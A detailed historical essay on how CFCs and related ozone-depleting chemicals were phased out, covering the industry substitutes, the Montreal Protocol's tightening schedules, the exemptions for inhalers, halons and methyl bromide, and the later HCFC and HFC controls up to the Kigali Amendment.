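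One was to change the liquid and add a rinse, as the telephone company AT&T did with the plant-based cleaner it developed with the chemical firm Petroferm and announced in January 1988. Terpenes, oily compounds from plants such as citrus fruit, dissolved the flux, and water then washed them off the board. AT&T had reason to hurry, because in 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council had named it one of America's largest emitters of CFCs, alongside General Motors, IBM and the US Air Force.

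Other manufacturers cleaned with water alone, or with water and detergent, often after switching to a flux that dissolved more easily. The materials were cheap and familiar, but factories had to buy new washing and drying machines and treat the dirty water.

No-clean soldering removed the cleaning step, so factories that adopted it no longer had to buy a cleaning liquid. It uses a flux that leaves little enough residue, and harmless enough residue, to stay on the board. Andersen and colleagues trace part of the idea to engineers at Ford's factory in São Paulo, who had used local plants to make a flux that was less corrosive after soldering than the usual pine-resin flux. A group of companies developed the process further.

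Companies that sold to the US military could not adopt these methods freely, because military specifications required them to clean with CFC solvents. Falkner calls the military the world's largest buyer of electronics, so its rules affected much of the industry. Before the specifications could change, somebody had to show that boards cleaned in other ways were reliable enough for aircraft and weapons.

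The Defense Department and its services first listed where they depended on ozone-depleting chemicals, then worked with contractors to find alternatives. Andersen co-chaired both the department's committee that approved new methods for electronics and aerospace manufacturing and the treaty's committee on solvents, which may have helped the two groups share evidence. The armed forces eventually dropped many of the specifications that required the chemicals.

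The EPA, AT&T and the Canadian company Nortel then organised the Industry Cooperative for Ozone Layer Protection to spread the new methods. Its members shared techniques instead of trying to profit from them separately. This was easier because few customers chose a telephone or computer based on how its maker had cleaned the circuit boards.

The group also pressured suppliers. An American law required labels on products made with ozone-depleting chemicals, but electronics companies said they could not trace the origin of thousands of small parts. The EPA quietly agreed not to apply the rule to them if they removed the chemicals from their supply chains. The companies told suppliers they would buy only certified parts, and offered to finance the change and pay more if necessary. In Thailand, members found that 80–90% of the solvent went into exports made by multinational companies, including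 their own. The companies promised to stop using it abroad within a year of stopping at home.

Progress was quick. Some factories had cut their CFC use by 95% by 1991, and almost every major electronics company committed to ending CFC use by 1995. According to Falkner, world consumption of CFC-113 fell 54%, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, though part of the fall may reflect lower use outside electronics. The treaty's first cut, of 20% in total CFC use, was not due until 1993. Falkner's 1988 figure is well above the 197,000 tonnes that AFEAS recorded for 1986, partly because demand was still growing and probably also because AFEAS did not cover every producer.

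Falkner offers three reasons for this speed: cleaning was a tiny part of the cost of a finished product, the industry did not depend on chemical companies as refrigerator makers did, and electronics firms already changed their products and processes often, so another change was less disruptive. Companies also did not have to wait for PAFT-style safety testing of an entirely new compound, because water and many of the other ingredients were already familiar.

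### Aerosols and foam

European aerosol makers had the easiest change to make, because American firms had given up CFCs a decade earlier. Some Europeans claimed there were no alternatives, even though the cans European firms sold in the United States had been free of CFCs since the American ban. They also hoped the chemical companies would supply a drop-in substitute, and in 1987 the companies suggested HCFC-22.

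The industry's united position lasted less than two years. Johnson Wax and another firm, Talbec, chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised their cans as "ozone friendly". HCFC-22 then looked like a poor choice to their competitors because it still destroyed some ozone. Most of the industry switched to hydrocarbons such as butane. Companies had to spend more at the start, since factories that fill cans with flammable gas need ventilation and leak detectors, but the propellant was cheaper than HCFCs. At the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut CFC use in aerosols by 90% by the end of 1990.

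Mexican firms handled the fire risk more cheaply by filling cans in open-air buildings, where the wind carried away any leaking gas. But hydrocarbons weigh less than CFCs, so the new cans felt half empty and customers suspected they had leaked. The Mexican government ran advertisements to explain that the cans held more of the product.

How easily manufacturers could stop using CFCs in foam depended on what the foam was for. Food packaging only had to hold its shape and keep a meal warm for a few minutes, and restaurant chains were under pressure to change. Environmental groups and schoolchildren had campaigned against McDonald's foam boxes, which were already disliked as litter. The EPA brought packaging companies and environmental groups together, and the companies agreed to stop using CFCs within a year. They would use HCFC-22 at first and move to hydrocarbons once factories could use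 them safely. In return, the environmental groups ended their campaign. The approval of HCFC-22 for food packaging in 1988 made the timetable possible.

Insulating foam took longer because its blowing agent also had to insulate, and some of the best candidates, such as HCFC-141b, were new chemicals that PAFT still had to test. In the mid-1990s, American refrigerator makers were using HCFCs in their insulation, which they could call "CFC-free" even though HCFCs also damage the ozone layer.

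Some designs used no foam and so needed no blowing agent. Andersen and colleagues criticise the treaty's foam experts for comparing foams only with other foams, when mineral wool or fibreglass could have insulated some products. They also say the experts paid too little attention to methyl formate, another blowing agent, and promoted fluorocarbons too strongly. The dependence on HCFCs may therefore have come partly from the range of options the experts considered, as well as from technical limits.

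### Greenfreeze

Household refrigerators are the best test of whether manufacturers needed HFC-134a. Manufacturers had rejected hydrocarbons such as propane for being flammable, but hydrocarbons are cheap and work with ordinary mineral oil.

In late 1991 Greenpeace began a campaign in Germany for a refrigerator without CFCs, HCFCs or HFCs. The established manufacturers were not interested. In June 1992 DKK Scharfenstein, an East German company close to bankruptcy, agreed with Greenpeace to make ten refrigerators as a trial. Greenpeace named the technology Greenfreeze and helped find buyers for it.

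The large German manufacturers campaigned against the new refrigerators at first. This damaged their reputation as the market moved towards Greenfreeze, and they soon adopted the technology themselves. By 1996, less than five years after the campaign began, about 90% of the German household refrigeration market used hydrocarbons. This was a serious blow to Hoechst, which had expected to sell HFC-134a to the same companies.

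Germany's experience supports Falkner's view that refrigerator makers had relied too readily on the chemical industry. The refrigerant was already known, and a company with little money quickly produced a working model, taking a risk that larger firms with established suppliers had little reason to take. The fire risk was manageable partly because a household refrigerator holds only a small amount of gas in a sealed circuit.

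Greenfreeze does not show that HFC-134a was unnecessary everywhere. A car's air conditioner holds more refrigerant than a household refrigerator, leaks more, and may break open near the passengers in a crash. Large commercial systems can hold far more than either. Falkner notes that hydrocarbons succeeded mainly in small refrigerators, and that the much larger commercial refrigeration market still relied heavily on HCFCs and HFCs.

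Even for household refrigerators, few countries followed Germany in switching to hydrocarbons. Switzerland and the Nordic countries were among those that did. In the United States, health and safety rules effectively kept hydrocarbon refrigerators off the market, and many people thought the European models used more energy. American manufacturers had also just redesigned their products around HFC-134a and had no reason to redesign them again.

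### What replaced CFCs

The table lists the main changes in each use. The dates show when a substitute spread through an industry or, where the change was gradual, when the most important steps happened.

| Use | Main substitutes | Dates | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols in Europe | Hydrocarbons | Most of the change between 1987 and 1990 | Cost of converting factories; hope for a drop-in substitute |
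| Food packaging foam | HCFC-22, then hydrocarbons | HCFC-22 approved in 1988 | Food-safety approval; fire safety |
| Electronics cleaning | Terpenes, water, no-clean soldering | AT&T's cleaner in 1988; CFC-113 use down 54% by 1992 | Military specifications; new equipment |
| Car air conditioning | HFC-134a; recycled CFC-12 for older cars | First plant in 1990; bulk supply from 1993 | Difficult synthesis; toxicity tests; new oils |
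| Household refrigerators in Germany | Hydrocarbons | Trial in 1992; about 90% of the market by 1996 | Fire risk; manufacturers' opposition |
| Household refrigerators in the United States | HFC-134a, with HCFCs in the foam | By the mid-1990s | New oils and compressors; safety rules against hydrocarbons |
| Commercial refrigeration | HCFC-22 and HFCs; less leakage | Gradual change during the 1990s | Large stock of old equipment; wait for new fluids |

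HCFCs and HFCs account for a smaller share of the phase-out than their political prominence suggests. Andersen and colleagues estimate that by 2017 only about 15% of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting chemicals had switched to HFCs and similar fluorinated chemicals. The other 85% had switched to not-in-kind alternatives, reduced leaks and waste, or disappeared because people could do without the product. Seidel and colleagues put this second group at "up to 85 percent", but Andersen is an author of both papers, so the two estimates are not independent.

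The estimate covers all ozone-depleting chemicals, so the share for CFCs alone may differ. But a small role for HFCs is plausible given the production figures. In 1996 companies made 83,700 tonnes of HFC-134a, about 9% by weight of the 976,000 tonnes of CFCs they made in 1986. Aerosols and CFC-113 accounted for 43% of that CFC total, and both uses moved largely to products without fluorocarbons.

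No comparable estimate separates conservation from not-in-kind alternatives or gives a separate share for HCFCs. Fluorocarbons were probably replacing more than 15% of former CFC use in the early 1990s, because many makers of foam and refrigeration equipment switched to HCFCs first and had to switch again later.

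## 1988 to 1999: how the schedule was tightened as substitutes arrived

Governments first tightened the schedule in London in June 1990. In November 1992 they agreed that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs at the start of 1996, two and a half years before the original treaty would have required them to halve production. Both times, most aerosol makers and many electronics firms could do without CFCs, while car makers and most refrigerator makers were still waiting for HFC-134a.

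The table shows the limits for industrial countries, with cuts measured from 1986. Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform are solvents that also destroy ozone.

| Limit | 1987 treaty | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs cut by 20% | July 1993 | Dropped | – |
| CFCs cut by 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| CFCs cut by 75% | – | – | January 1994 |
| CFCs cut by 85% | – | January 1997 | – |
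| CFC production ends | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |
| Halon production ends | – | January 2000 | January 1994 |
| Carbon tetrachloride production ends | Not covered | January 2000 | January 1996 |
| Methyl chloroform production ends | Not covered | January 2005 | January 1996 |
| HCFC use ends | Not covered | 2040 at the latest, not binding | 2030, with nearly all gone by 2020 |

The London schedule was looser than the original for the eighteen months from July 1993. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) replaced the 20% cut due that month with a 50% cut in 1995, so countries could stay at their 1986 level until then. An earlier UNEP draft had a 20% cut in 1993 but no 50% cut.

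For the ozone layer, total production matters more than any single date. From January 1993 to the end of 2000, the 1987 treaty allowed CFC production equal to 5.75 times the 1986 amount, and half the 1986 amount every year after that. Counted from the same date, the draft would have allowed a total of 3.65 times the 1986 amount, the London schedule allowed 3.45 times, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed 1.5 times. These figures exclude the extra CFCs that producers could make for developing countries.

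### 1989: an end date with a condition

The European Community moved first. According to Falkner, Germany wanted it to stop using CFCs by 1995, the European Commission proposed 1997, and France, Britain and Spain argued for 2000. In March 1989 the Community decided to ban the five CFCs by 2000 and to seek a worldwide phase-out from 1997.

A day later President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would also stop by 2000, "provided that safe substitutes are available". Toxicologists were still testing HFC-134a, and if it had failed, this condition would have let American firms keep making CFC-12 for car air conditioners.

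The treaty's members held their first meeting in Helsinki in May 1989. UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989) records that Robert Watson, an American atmospheric scientist, told them that halving CFC production would not be enough. Even if every country carried out the 1987 treaty, chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from about 3 parts per billion to more than 6 within a few decades, and the ozone hole would never close. Most delegations supported a cut of at least 85%.

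In UNEP's *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (1989), which was not legally binding, governments agreed to end CFC production and use "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000". Unlike Bush, they did not make the date conditional on safe substitutes, although they cited the rapid development of substitutes and promised to accelerate it. For halons, which had fewer alternatives, they promised only to act "as soon as feasible".

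By then, makers of aerosols and food packaging could buy substitutes, and electronics firms could replace some of their CFC-113 with AT&T's plant-based cleaner. But nobody was selling HFC-134a for refrigerators or cars, and the new HCFCs for insulating foam were still being tested. Governments had chosen an end date for every use before several large uses had a proven substitute.

### Who judged what was feasible

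The 1987 treaty required expert reviews before governments changed the limits. UNEP started early, setting up four panels in October 1988 on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. Stephen Andersen of the EPA and Victor Buxton, a Canadian, co-chaired the technology panel.

According to Andersen and colleagues, the panel's two chairs first organised a workshop in The Hague to persuade Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, that the panel should include companies already trying to give up CFCs. Tolba agreed, and let the chairs recruit experts themselves instead of accepting government nominees. They looked for engineers from companies and armed forces that had pledged to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. For the first report, they excluded experts from the companies that made those chemicals.

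Andersen had tried a similar approach at the EPA in 1987. The agency usually hired academic consultants to argue that a change was feasible, and industry then hired experts to argue that it was not. Andersen thought respected engineers from companies already looking for solutions would be harder for opponents to dismiss and could also help put the alternatives into practice.

After 1989, committees did most of the detailed work, each covering one group of uses, such as solvents, foam, refrigeration or halons. The panel could therefore ask separately what each user needed. A factory cleaning circuit boards, for example, needed reliable boards but not necessarily another solvent.

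The halon committee's chairs were Thomas Morehouse, who was responsible for ending halon use in the US Air Force, and Gary Taylor, who led the group that set halon standards at the US National Fire Protection Association. About 90% of halon emissions came from testing equipment and training firefighters, so Morehouse and Taylor organised the research and demonstrations needed to stop both. Other experts showed that water sprinklers could protect most electronic equipment and that companies could protect their data by keeping copies elsewhere. Andersen and colleagues credit this work with persuading governments to end halon production in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production.

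In its first report, in 1989, the panel concluded that existing technology could reduce use of the five CFCs by more than 95% by 2000. It expected further progress to make complete elimination likely by then. For solvents, it estimated that users could eliminate 90–95% of ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000.

The phrase "existing technology" overstated what was available. Refrigeration and air conditioning had accounted for 23% of CFC production in 1986, so a 95% cut almost certainly depended on chemicals that nobody was yet making commercially. Falkner also points out that DuPont and other large producers had already accepted an eventual phase-out. The panel probably contributed most by giving governments a public, use-by-use case for a date that some companies already thought possible.

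### How the panel handled conflicts of interest

Excluding CFC producers removed one conflict of interest, but choosing members from companies that had pledged to phase out CFCs may have introduced another bias. Those members had reason to be optimistic, and some of their employers would benefit if competitors had to make the same change. The chairs seem to have accepted this because they would otherwise have had to rely on people who might benefit from delay.

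The panel's members were supposed to give their own technical judgement, not speak for their employers, and UNEP published their findings without letting governments censor them. Companies that disliked the panel's conclusions could still lobby their governments. Because the panel could only advise, a biased member could do less harm, but Falkner argues that industry experts still influenced governments by shaping what seemed technically possible.

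The panel later let experts from chemical producers join. Andersen and colleagues, who include two of its former co-chairs, acknowledge that some committees became biased. They say the refrigeration committee underestimated how safely engineers could use flammable refrigerants such as hydrocarbons. They also say it was too enthusiastic about using carbon dioxide in car air conditioners, an approach that had made little progress. Some members also stayed on after the panel no longer needed their skills. These problems suggest that recruiting experts from users worked best while those users were trying to change.

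### London, June 1990: a binding end date

The Helsinki date was not yet law, and a proposal in UNEP's *Second Session Of The First Meeting Of The Open-Ended Working Group* would have delayed the phase-out, cutting CFC use by 95% by the end of the century and ending it only in 2005.

According to Hansard (1990), the European Community went to London seeking a 50% cut in CFCs by 1991–92, an 85% cut by 1995–96 and a complete phase-out by 1997 if possible. The United States and Japan preferred 2000. Falkner attributes much of this difference to the companies involved, since Germany's Hoechst was ready for an early phase-out, while DuPont doubted that producers could meet a 1997 deadline.

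UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records an observer group's estimate that, under Tolba's proposals, companies would make about 5.5 million tonnes of CFCs before the phase-out was complete, compared with about 2 million under the Community's. Governments agreed to complete the phase-out by 2000. In a declaration published by UNEP, thirteen countries, including West Germany, Canada and Australia, then said that they would go further than the treaty required and that they were convinced better alternatives were available.

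Under the London text, governments could vote to allow some halon production after 2000 for essential uses without adequate alternatives, but there was no such exemption for CFCs. Governments also agreed to review the CFC schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". Companies therefore knew that the next review was more likely to bring the end date forward than to delay it.

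Governments changed the CFC dates by adjustment, so the new dates bound every member. The new limits took effect on 7 March 1991 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1991). Adding carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the treaty required an amendment. Electronics firms had made progress with other cleaning methods, which weakened methyl chloroform producers' case against controls.

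Substitutes had advanced since Helsinki, but not for every use. European aerosol makers and electronics firms had proven alternatives, and garages could recycle CFC-12. But ICI's first HFC-134a plant was four months from opening, and the toxicity tests were not finished. Makers of car air conditioners and many refrigerators now had a legal deadline but no substitute they could buy in quantity.

Governments were more cautious about restricting HCFCs because many companies planned to use them in place of CFCs. In London they agreed only to a voluntary end date of 2040, or 2020 if possible. Producers, including DuPont in Congress, had warned that the threat of a ban would discourage investment.

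### Paying developing countries to switch

The new schedule also depended on about 100 countries that had not joined the treaty. Industrial countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs, but use was growing quickly elsewhere. The countries outside the treaty included China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people. Their governments did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to solve a problem that richer countries had caused.

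In London the parties created the Multilateral Fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of phasing out CFCs. These were the extra costs of using a substitute, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory, not the whole cost of building or running the factory. Developing countries that qualified for the treaty's ten-year delay could apply to the fund for money.

The Fund's initial budget for 1991–1993 was $160 million, rising to as much as $240 million if large countries such as China and India joined the treaty. Even $240 million was less than half of what DuPont says it spent on substitutes. Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major users joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

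Governments disagreed about who should control the Fund's money. Developing countries wanted a committee answerable to the treaty's members. One large potential contributor wanted the World Bank to finance investments and insisted that the Fund set no precedent for other negotiations. The Fund's executive committee came to include equal numbers of developing and industrial countries, and agencies such as the World Bank carried out the projects.

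Access to patented substitutes was harder to settle. At Helsinki, developing countries and some others had supported free transfer of the technology for making substitutes. In London, one developing country complained that industrial countries passed laws to stop exports of harmful technology but claimed they could not guarantee access to safer technology. Other delegates worried that a few companies would make excessive profits.

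Governments rejected compulsory licensing, which would have forced patent holders to let others use their inventions for a fee. Maxwell and Briscoe say the agreement promised easier access to technology without specifying how companies would provide it. The Fund could help pay for patents and royalties, but it could not make DuPont or ICI sell a licence. A factory could buy HFC-134a from them, but a small CFC producer might have no way to start making it.

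For users who could switch to water-based cleaning or hydrocarbons, the Fund's rules were a bigger constraint than the patent dispute. Andersen and colleagues complain that the Fund usually paid only for the cuts the treaty required, so countries that wanted to move faster could not get help. It also sometimes deducted a factory's expected energy savings from its grant, which made efficient equipment less attractive. Even so, the Fund had financed more than $3 billion of work by 2018, including training and national offices that tracked each country's use.

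### The American tax on CFCs

The United States also made CFCs more expensive at home by taxing them. Congress passed the tax in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1989, not in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, where Maxwell and Briscoe place it. The tax took effect on 1 January 1990, six months before the London meeting.

The tax began at $1.37 a pound, multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion potential (ODP). For CFC-12, which has an ODP of 1, the tax was about $3.02 a kilogram. Added to the 1987 price, it raised the cost of CFC-12 to roughly $4.30–4.80 a kilogram, close to the lower end of what the EPA's experts had expected the new chemicals to cost. The tax therefore removed much of the price advantage that had discouraged companies from developing substitutes in the 1970s.

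The US tax on CFCs gave companies a reason to switch early, even though the treaty's 50% cut was still years away. CFC-113 has an ozone depletion potential of 0.8, so an electronics factory using 50 tonnes a year would have owed about $121,000 in 1990, a bill it could avoid by changing its cleaning process. The tax did not apply to HCFCs or recycled CFCs, so it also encouraged firms to switch to HCFCs and recover old refrigerant. Congress taxed existing stocks as well, so dealers could not avoid the tax entirely by stockpiling.

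Congress made some allowance for uses that were harder to change. It did not tax CFCs for rigid insulating foam in 1990 and taxed them at a reduced rate for the next three years. In 1992 it raised the main rate to $3.35 a pound for 1993, $4.35 for 1994 and $5.35 for 1995, which brought the 1995 tax on CFC-12 to almost $12 a kilogram.

The tax's separate effect on switching is hard to measure, because falling production limits would have pushed up prices anyway. Its clearest effect was that less of the price increase went to DuPont and other producers.

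### 1991 and 1992: the date moves to 1996

In its second report, in 1991, the technology panel found that users were cutting CFC use faster than the London schedule required. It predicted that use would fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years before the legal deadline, and said that users could eliminate almost all CFCs between 1995 and 1997.

Scientists were finding greater ozone losses than they had expected. In February 1992, after DuPont had urged the EPA to speed up the timetable, President Bush announced that the United States would stop producing CFCs by the end of 1995. HFC-134a, a CFC substitute, was already in production, but only in small quantities.

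In Copenhagen that November, governments agreed on the same end date for all industrial countries, with some exemptions. Falkner describes the agreement on CFCs as relatively uncontroversial. By then, electronics firms and aerosol makers needed little more time, and some foam makers could use HCFCs. But 1992 output of HFC-134a was still only 1.5% of 1987 CFC-12 production, so governments were relying on new factories to supply car and refrigerator makers within about three years. The hydrocarbon refrigerators that later took over the German market were still being trialled.

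Factories making the substitutes were ready in time to supply new products, but CFCs were much harder to replace in existing equipment. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, the same year that American car makers planned to introduce models with HFC-134a. The car makers warned that 140 million existing cars would need CFC-12 for servicing. Recycling could supply only part of what they needed, so the US government, worried about angry car owners, asked DuPont to continue production for another year. The request embarrassed the government, which had been pressing for a faster phase-out.

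### HCFCs and later amendments

The hardest arguments in Copenhagen were about HCFCs. Governments agreed to a binding phase-out that would end nearly all use by 2020 and the rest by 2030. American negotiators wanted the later date for air conditioners in large buildings, and France supported them. DuPont and France's Atochem were the leading HCFC producers, so the extra decade benefited producers in both countries as well as owners of long-lasting equipment.

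At the 1995 meeting in Vienna, the technology panel reported that phasing out HCFCs by 2015 was technically possible but would cost too much, because many machines would still have years of use left. Governments moved the official end date to 2020 but allowed another ten years of HCFC use for servicing existing equipment. Environmental groups complained that this mainly protected industry. By then companies had begun to use HFCs in new refrigeration equipment, but owners of older machines had fewer options.

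The Copenhagen amendment also extended the controls to methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil and crops, and industrial countries agreed to freeze production at its 1991 level from 1995. The 1997 Montreal amendment added rules on trade in methyl bromide with countries outside the agreement. The 1999 Beijing amendment added controls on HCFC production to the earlier limits on use, and banned bromochloromethane, another ozone-depleting chemical.

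### Learning by trial, or following industry?

Charles Sabel and David Victor see this process as an example of "experimentalist governance", in which governments set a broad goal and revise their rules as they learn what works. In their book *Fixing the Climate*, as summarised by the International Science Council (2022), they argue that the treaty began with only a "thin" consensus about the danger and few detailed instructions. Companies and local regulators had to find solutions for particular uses, and regular reviews helped others learn from them. Victor argues that people have paid too little attention to how the treaty's institutions helped countries "learn which experiments worked".

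Electronics cleaning fits this account well. Companies that had expected to need a new solvent found other methods by trying them in their own factories. The solvents committee helped spread what they learned, and governments could tighten the schedule with more confidence. A treaty that had specified a replacement for CFC-113 in 1987 might have led companies to a worse solution.

Falkner gives companies a larger role, arguing that producers and users decided which technologies to develop and so limited what governments thought they could require. The slow phase-out of HCFCs supports him, since the companies with most to lose from an early ban helped secure later dates. But the same companies could not stop electronics firms from abandoning fluorocarbon solvents. Industry had most influence where users depended on a few chemical producers. Some users could experiment on their own instead,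 and the treaty's members learned most in those cases.

Sabel and Victor also argue that diplomacy usually follows practical experiments instead of leading them. This describes the move of the deadline from 2000 to 1996 better than the original choice of 2000. Governments in Helsinki chose that date before the technology panel had reported and before anyone was selling HFC-134a. The experiments helped governments shorten the deadline, but many companies ran them because they already expected CFCs to become scarce.

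## 1996 to 2026: late exemptions and substitutes that caused new harm

Asthma patients still depended on CFCs when industrial countries stopped making them for almost every use on 1 January 1996. The parties had planned for such cases in Copenhagen in 1992, when they agreed on a test for essential-use exemptions. A government could apply to produce a stated quantity for a stated year.

A use qualified for an exemption only if it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. The government had to show that users had taken all economically feasible steps to reduce their use and emissions, and that stockpiles and recycling could not supply enough. The technology panel examined each request before the parties decided. Approvals soon expired, so anyone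 who still depended on CFCs had to make the case again.

### Asthma inhalers

The largest exemption was for metered-dose inhalers, pocket devices that spray a measured puff of medicine. In the late 1990s they used roughly 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year worldwide, about 1% of total CFC production in 1986.

HFC-134a could replace CFCs as the propellant, but the rest of the inhaler had to change too. The additives that kept the drug evenly mixed in CFCs did not dissolve well in HFC-134a, and the valve seals behaved differently. Drug companies also ran their own safety tests, because patients would inhale the gas every day for years. Regulators then required trials of each reformulated product.

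The first HFC inhaler went on sale in Britain in 1995, and American regulators approved one the following year. These inhalers did little for patients who took other drugs, so governments ended the exemptions one medicine at a time. The United States stopped sales of CFC inhalers for albuterol, the most common asthma drug, at the end of 2008, and of the last CFC inhalers at the end of 2013. Many American patients paid more because the new inhalers were under patent and the cheap generics had used CFCs.

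Developing countries had to stop making CFCs in 2010, and several then needed their own exemptions for inhalers. China's was about 970 tonnes for 2010 and about 180 tonnes for 2015, the last year for which the parties approved CFCs for this use. The inhaler exemption had lasted twenty years, but the quantities were small and kept falling, and no patient had to give up a medicine before another was available.

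Inhaler makers now have to change propellants again because HFC-134a is a strong greenhouse gas. Governments discussed inhalers with less harmful propellants, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN negotiations.

### Halons in aircraft

Aircraft still have no full replacement for halon-1301. An extinguisher in an engine or cargo hold must be light, work in the cold and put out a fire that nobody can reach, and halon-1301 meets these requirements well. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) attributes the continued use of halon-1301 on aircraft to the lack of effective alternatives.

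The parties handled the remaining need for halon mostly without exemptions. When industrial countries stopped producing it in 1994, the parties judged that existing stocks could meet that need. Companies recovered halon from old systems in buildings and ships and resold it to airlines and armed forces.

That supply is finite, and UNEP describes its long-term future as uncertain. The parties have asked for more information for an expert report in 2027 and for further work with the UN's aviation agency. In more than thirty years, the ban on production has not forced a replacement for this use. Recycled halon probably weakened the incentive to find one, since airlines could keep buying a product that regulators already trusted. The market is also small, and proving a new extinguisher safe for aircraft is expensive.

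### Methyl bromide and a looser test

Farmers inject the pesticide methyl bromide into soil before planting, mainly for strawberries and tomatoes, to kill worms, fungi and weeds at once. Industrial countries agreed to phase it out by 2005, but allowed a different kind of exemption.

Under the critical-use test, a government had to show that losing methyl bromide for a particular use would cause "significant market disruption" and that the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to the crop and local conditions. It did not have to show that society needed the product. Users had to limit emissions and draw on existing stocks, and the government had to show that research on alternatives was under way.

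For 2005 the parties allowed the United States about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than a third of what it had used in 1991. Gareau reports that the American government threatened in 2003 to leave the treaty. He argues that the change in wording shifted the treaty's focus from the welfare of society to the market performance of individual growers. Strawberry farmers could qualify by showing that alternatives would reduce their sales, so a grower who had not prepared for the deadline might have a stronger case than one who had.

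Producers benefited too. American suppliers held thousands of tonnes of methyl bromide in stock while their government asked for permission to make more. Gareau also says the expert committee on methyl bromide included people with ties to the industry, and that its members disagreed about whether alternatives were feasible. Many of the treaty's industry experts on CFCs had worked for companies that wanted to stop using them, whereas methyl bromide's producers and users mostly wanted to keep it.

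Growers had some justification for seeking exemptions for methyl bromide, because alternatives worked better in some soils than in others, and some were toxic fumigants that regulators also restricted. The exemptions also shrank, and the United States made its last request for 2016. In 2010, Gareau predicted that without clear economic gains for the United States, future phase-outs would be "unlikely at the worst, sluggish at best". The phase-out of methyl bromide on farms was sluggish. The treaty still does not limit its use to treat traded goods for pests, although governments have to report the quantities.

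Gareau argues more broadly that CFCs were an unusually favourable case because their largest producers had something else to sell. The comparison with methyl bromide supports him, but it does not separate the effect of having an alternative to sell from the effect of how the exemption test was worded. Methyl bromide had a looser exemption and a less willing industry, and the industry's resistance helps explain why the exemption was loose.

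### HCFCs: a bridge with a late end date

The parties had accepted HCFCs only as temporary substitutes for CFCs, and industrial countries had to stop using them by 2030. Developing countries could increase their use until 2015, but had to hold it at that level from 2016 and stop in 2040.

Use of HCFCs grew quickly in developing countries, especially the use of HCFC-22 in air conditioners. In 2007 Micronesia, a Pacific island state, began a campaign for earlier phase-out dates. Its supporters included the United States, the European Union, Brazil and Argentina, and the parties agreed within six months. The campaign appealed partly because some HCFCs warm the climate up to about 2,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

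Developing countries now had to freeze their use of HCFCs in 2013, cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and end nearly all of it by 2030. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, from 2030 to 2040 they may use an average of 2.5% of their 2009–2010 level each year, but only to service refrigerators and air conditioners that already existed on 1 January 2030. In July 2025 governments agreed to leave this allowance unchanged.

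The 2007 decision dealt with ozone depletion but did little to determine what would replace HCFCs. Many factories switched to HFCs, which the treaty did not yet limit.

### HFCs: what governments knew, and when

Scientists already knew in 1990 that HFCs would warm the climate. That year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, estimated that a kilogram of HFC-134a would cause 1,200 times as much warming over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Its figure for CFC-12 was 7,300. Replacing CFC-12 with the same mass of HFC-134a would therefore reduce the warming by about 84% and eliminate the damage to ozone.

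On those figures, HFC-134a was a reasonable choice for car air conditioners. HFCs became a problem later, when hundreds of millions of people bought refrigerators and air conditioners as incomes rose, and HFCs replaced HCFCs as well as CFCs. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, counted HFCs among the gases that industrial countries had to limit, but set no limits for developing countries.

In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed using the Montreal Protocol to restrict HFC production. Legal experts at the UN climate convention objected that HFCs were the convention's responsibility. Supporters replied that the climate agreements dealt with emissions, while the Montreal Protocol could limit production. Governments agreed to restrict HFC production under the Protocol in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016.

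| | Most industrial countries | Developing countries, Group 1 | Developing countries, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | United States, most of the EU | China, Brazil | India, Saudi Arabia |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut of 10% | 2019 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Final cut | 85% by 2036 | 80% by 2045 | 85% by 2047 |

Refindustry's *UNEP partners assess Kigali delivery ahead of 2029 HFC cut* notes that Group 1's freeze has already taken effect and its first reduction is due in 2029. The limits weight each HFC by its warming effect, as the original treaty weighted CFCs by their effect on ozone. The HFC schedule does not go to zero, as the CFC schedule did.

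Governments adopted these limits as an amendment, printed in FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the Kigali Amendment would avoid 0.3–0.5 °C of warming by 2100 (Braun, 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*). The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1 °C by 2050, because CFCs are strong greenhouse gases. HFCs cancelled only part of that benefit. But the 1990 figures were good enough to justify limiting HFCs from the start, and governments waited 26 years to agree on a limit.

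### Breakdown products that persist

Chemical companies responded to pressure over HFCs with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which have a double bond between two carbon atoms. The bond makes them break down in the air within days or weeks, so they cause very little warming. HFO-1234yf has replaced HFC-134a in many new cars.

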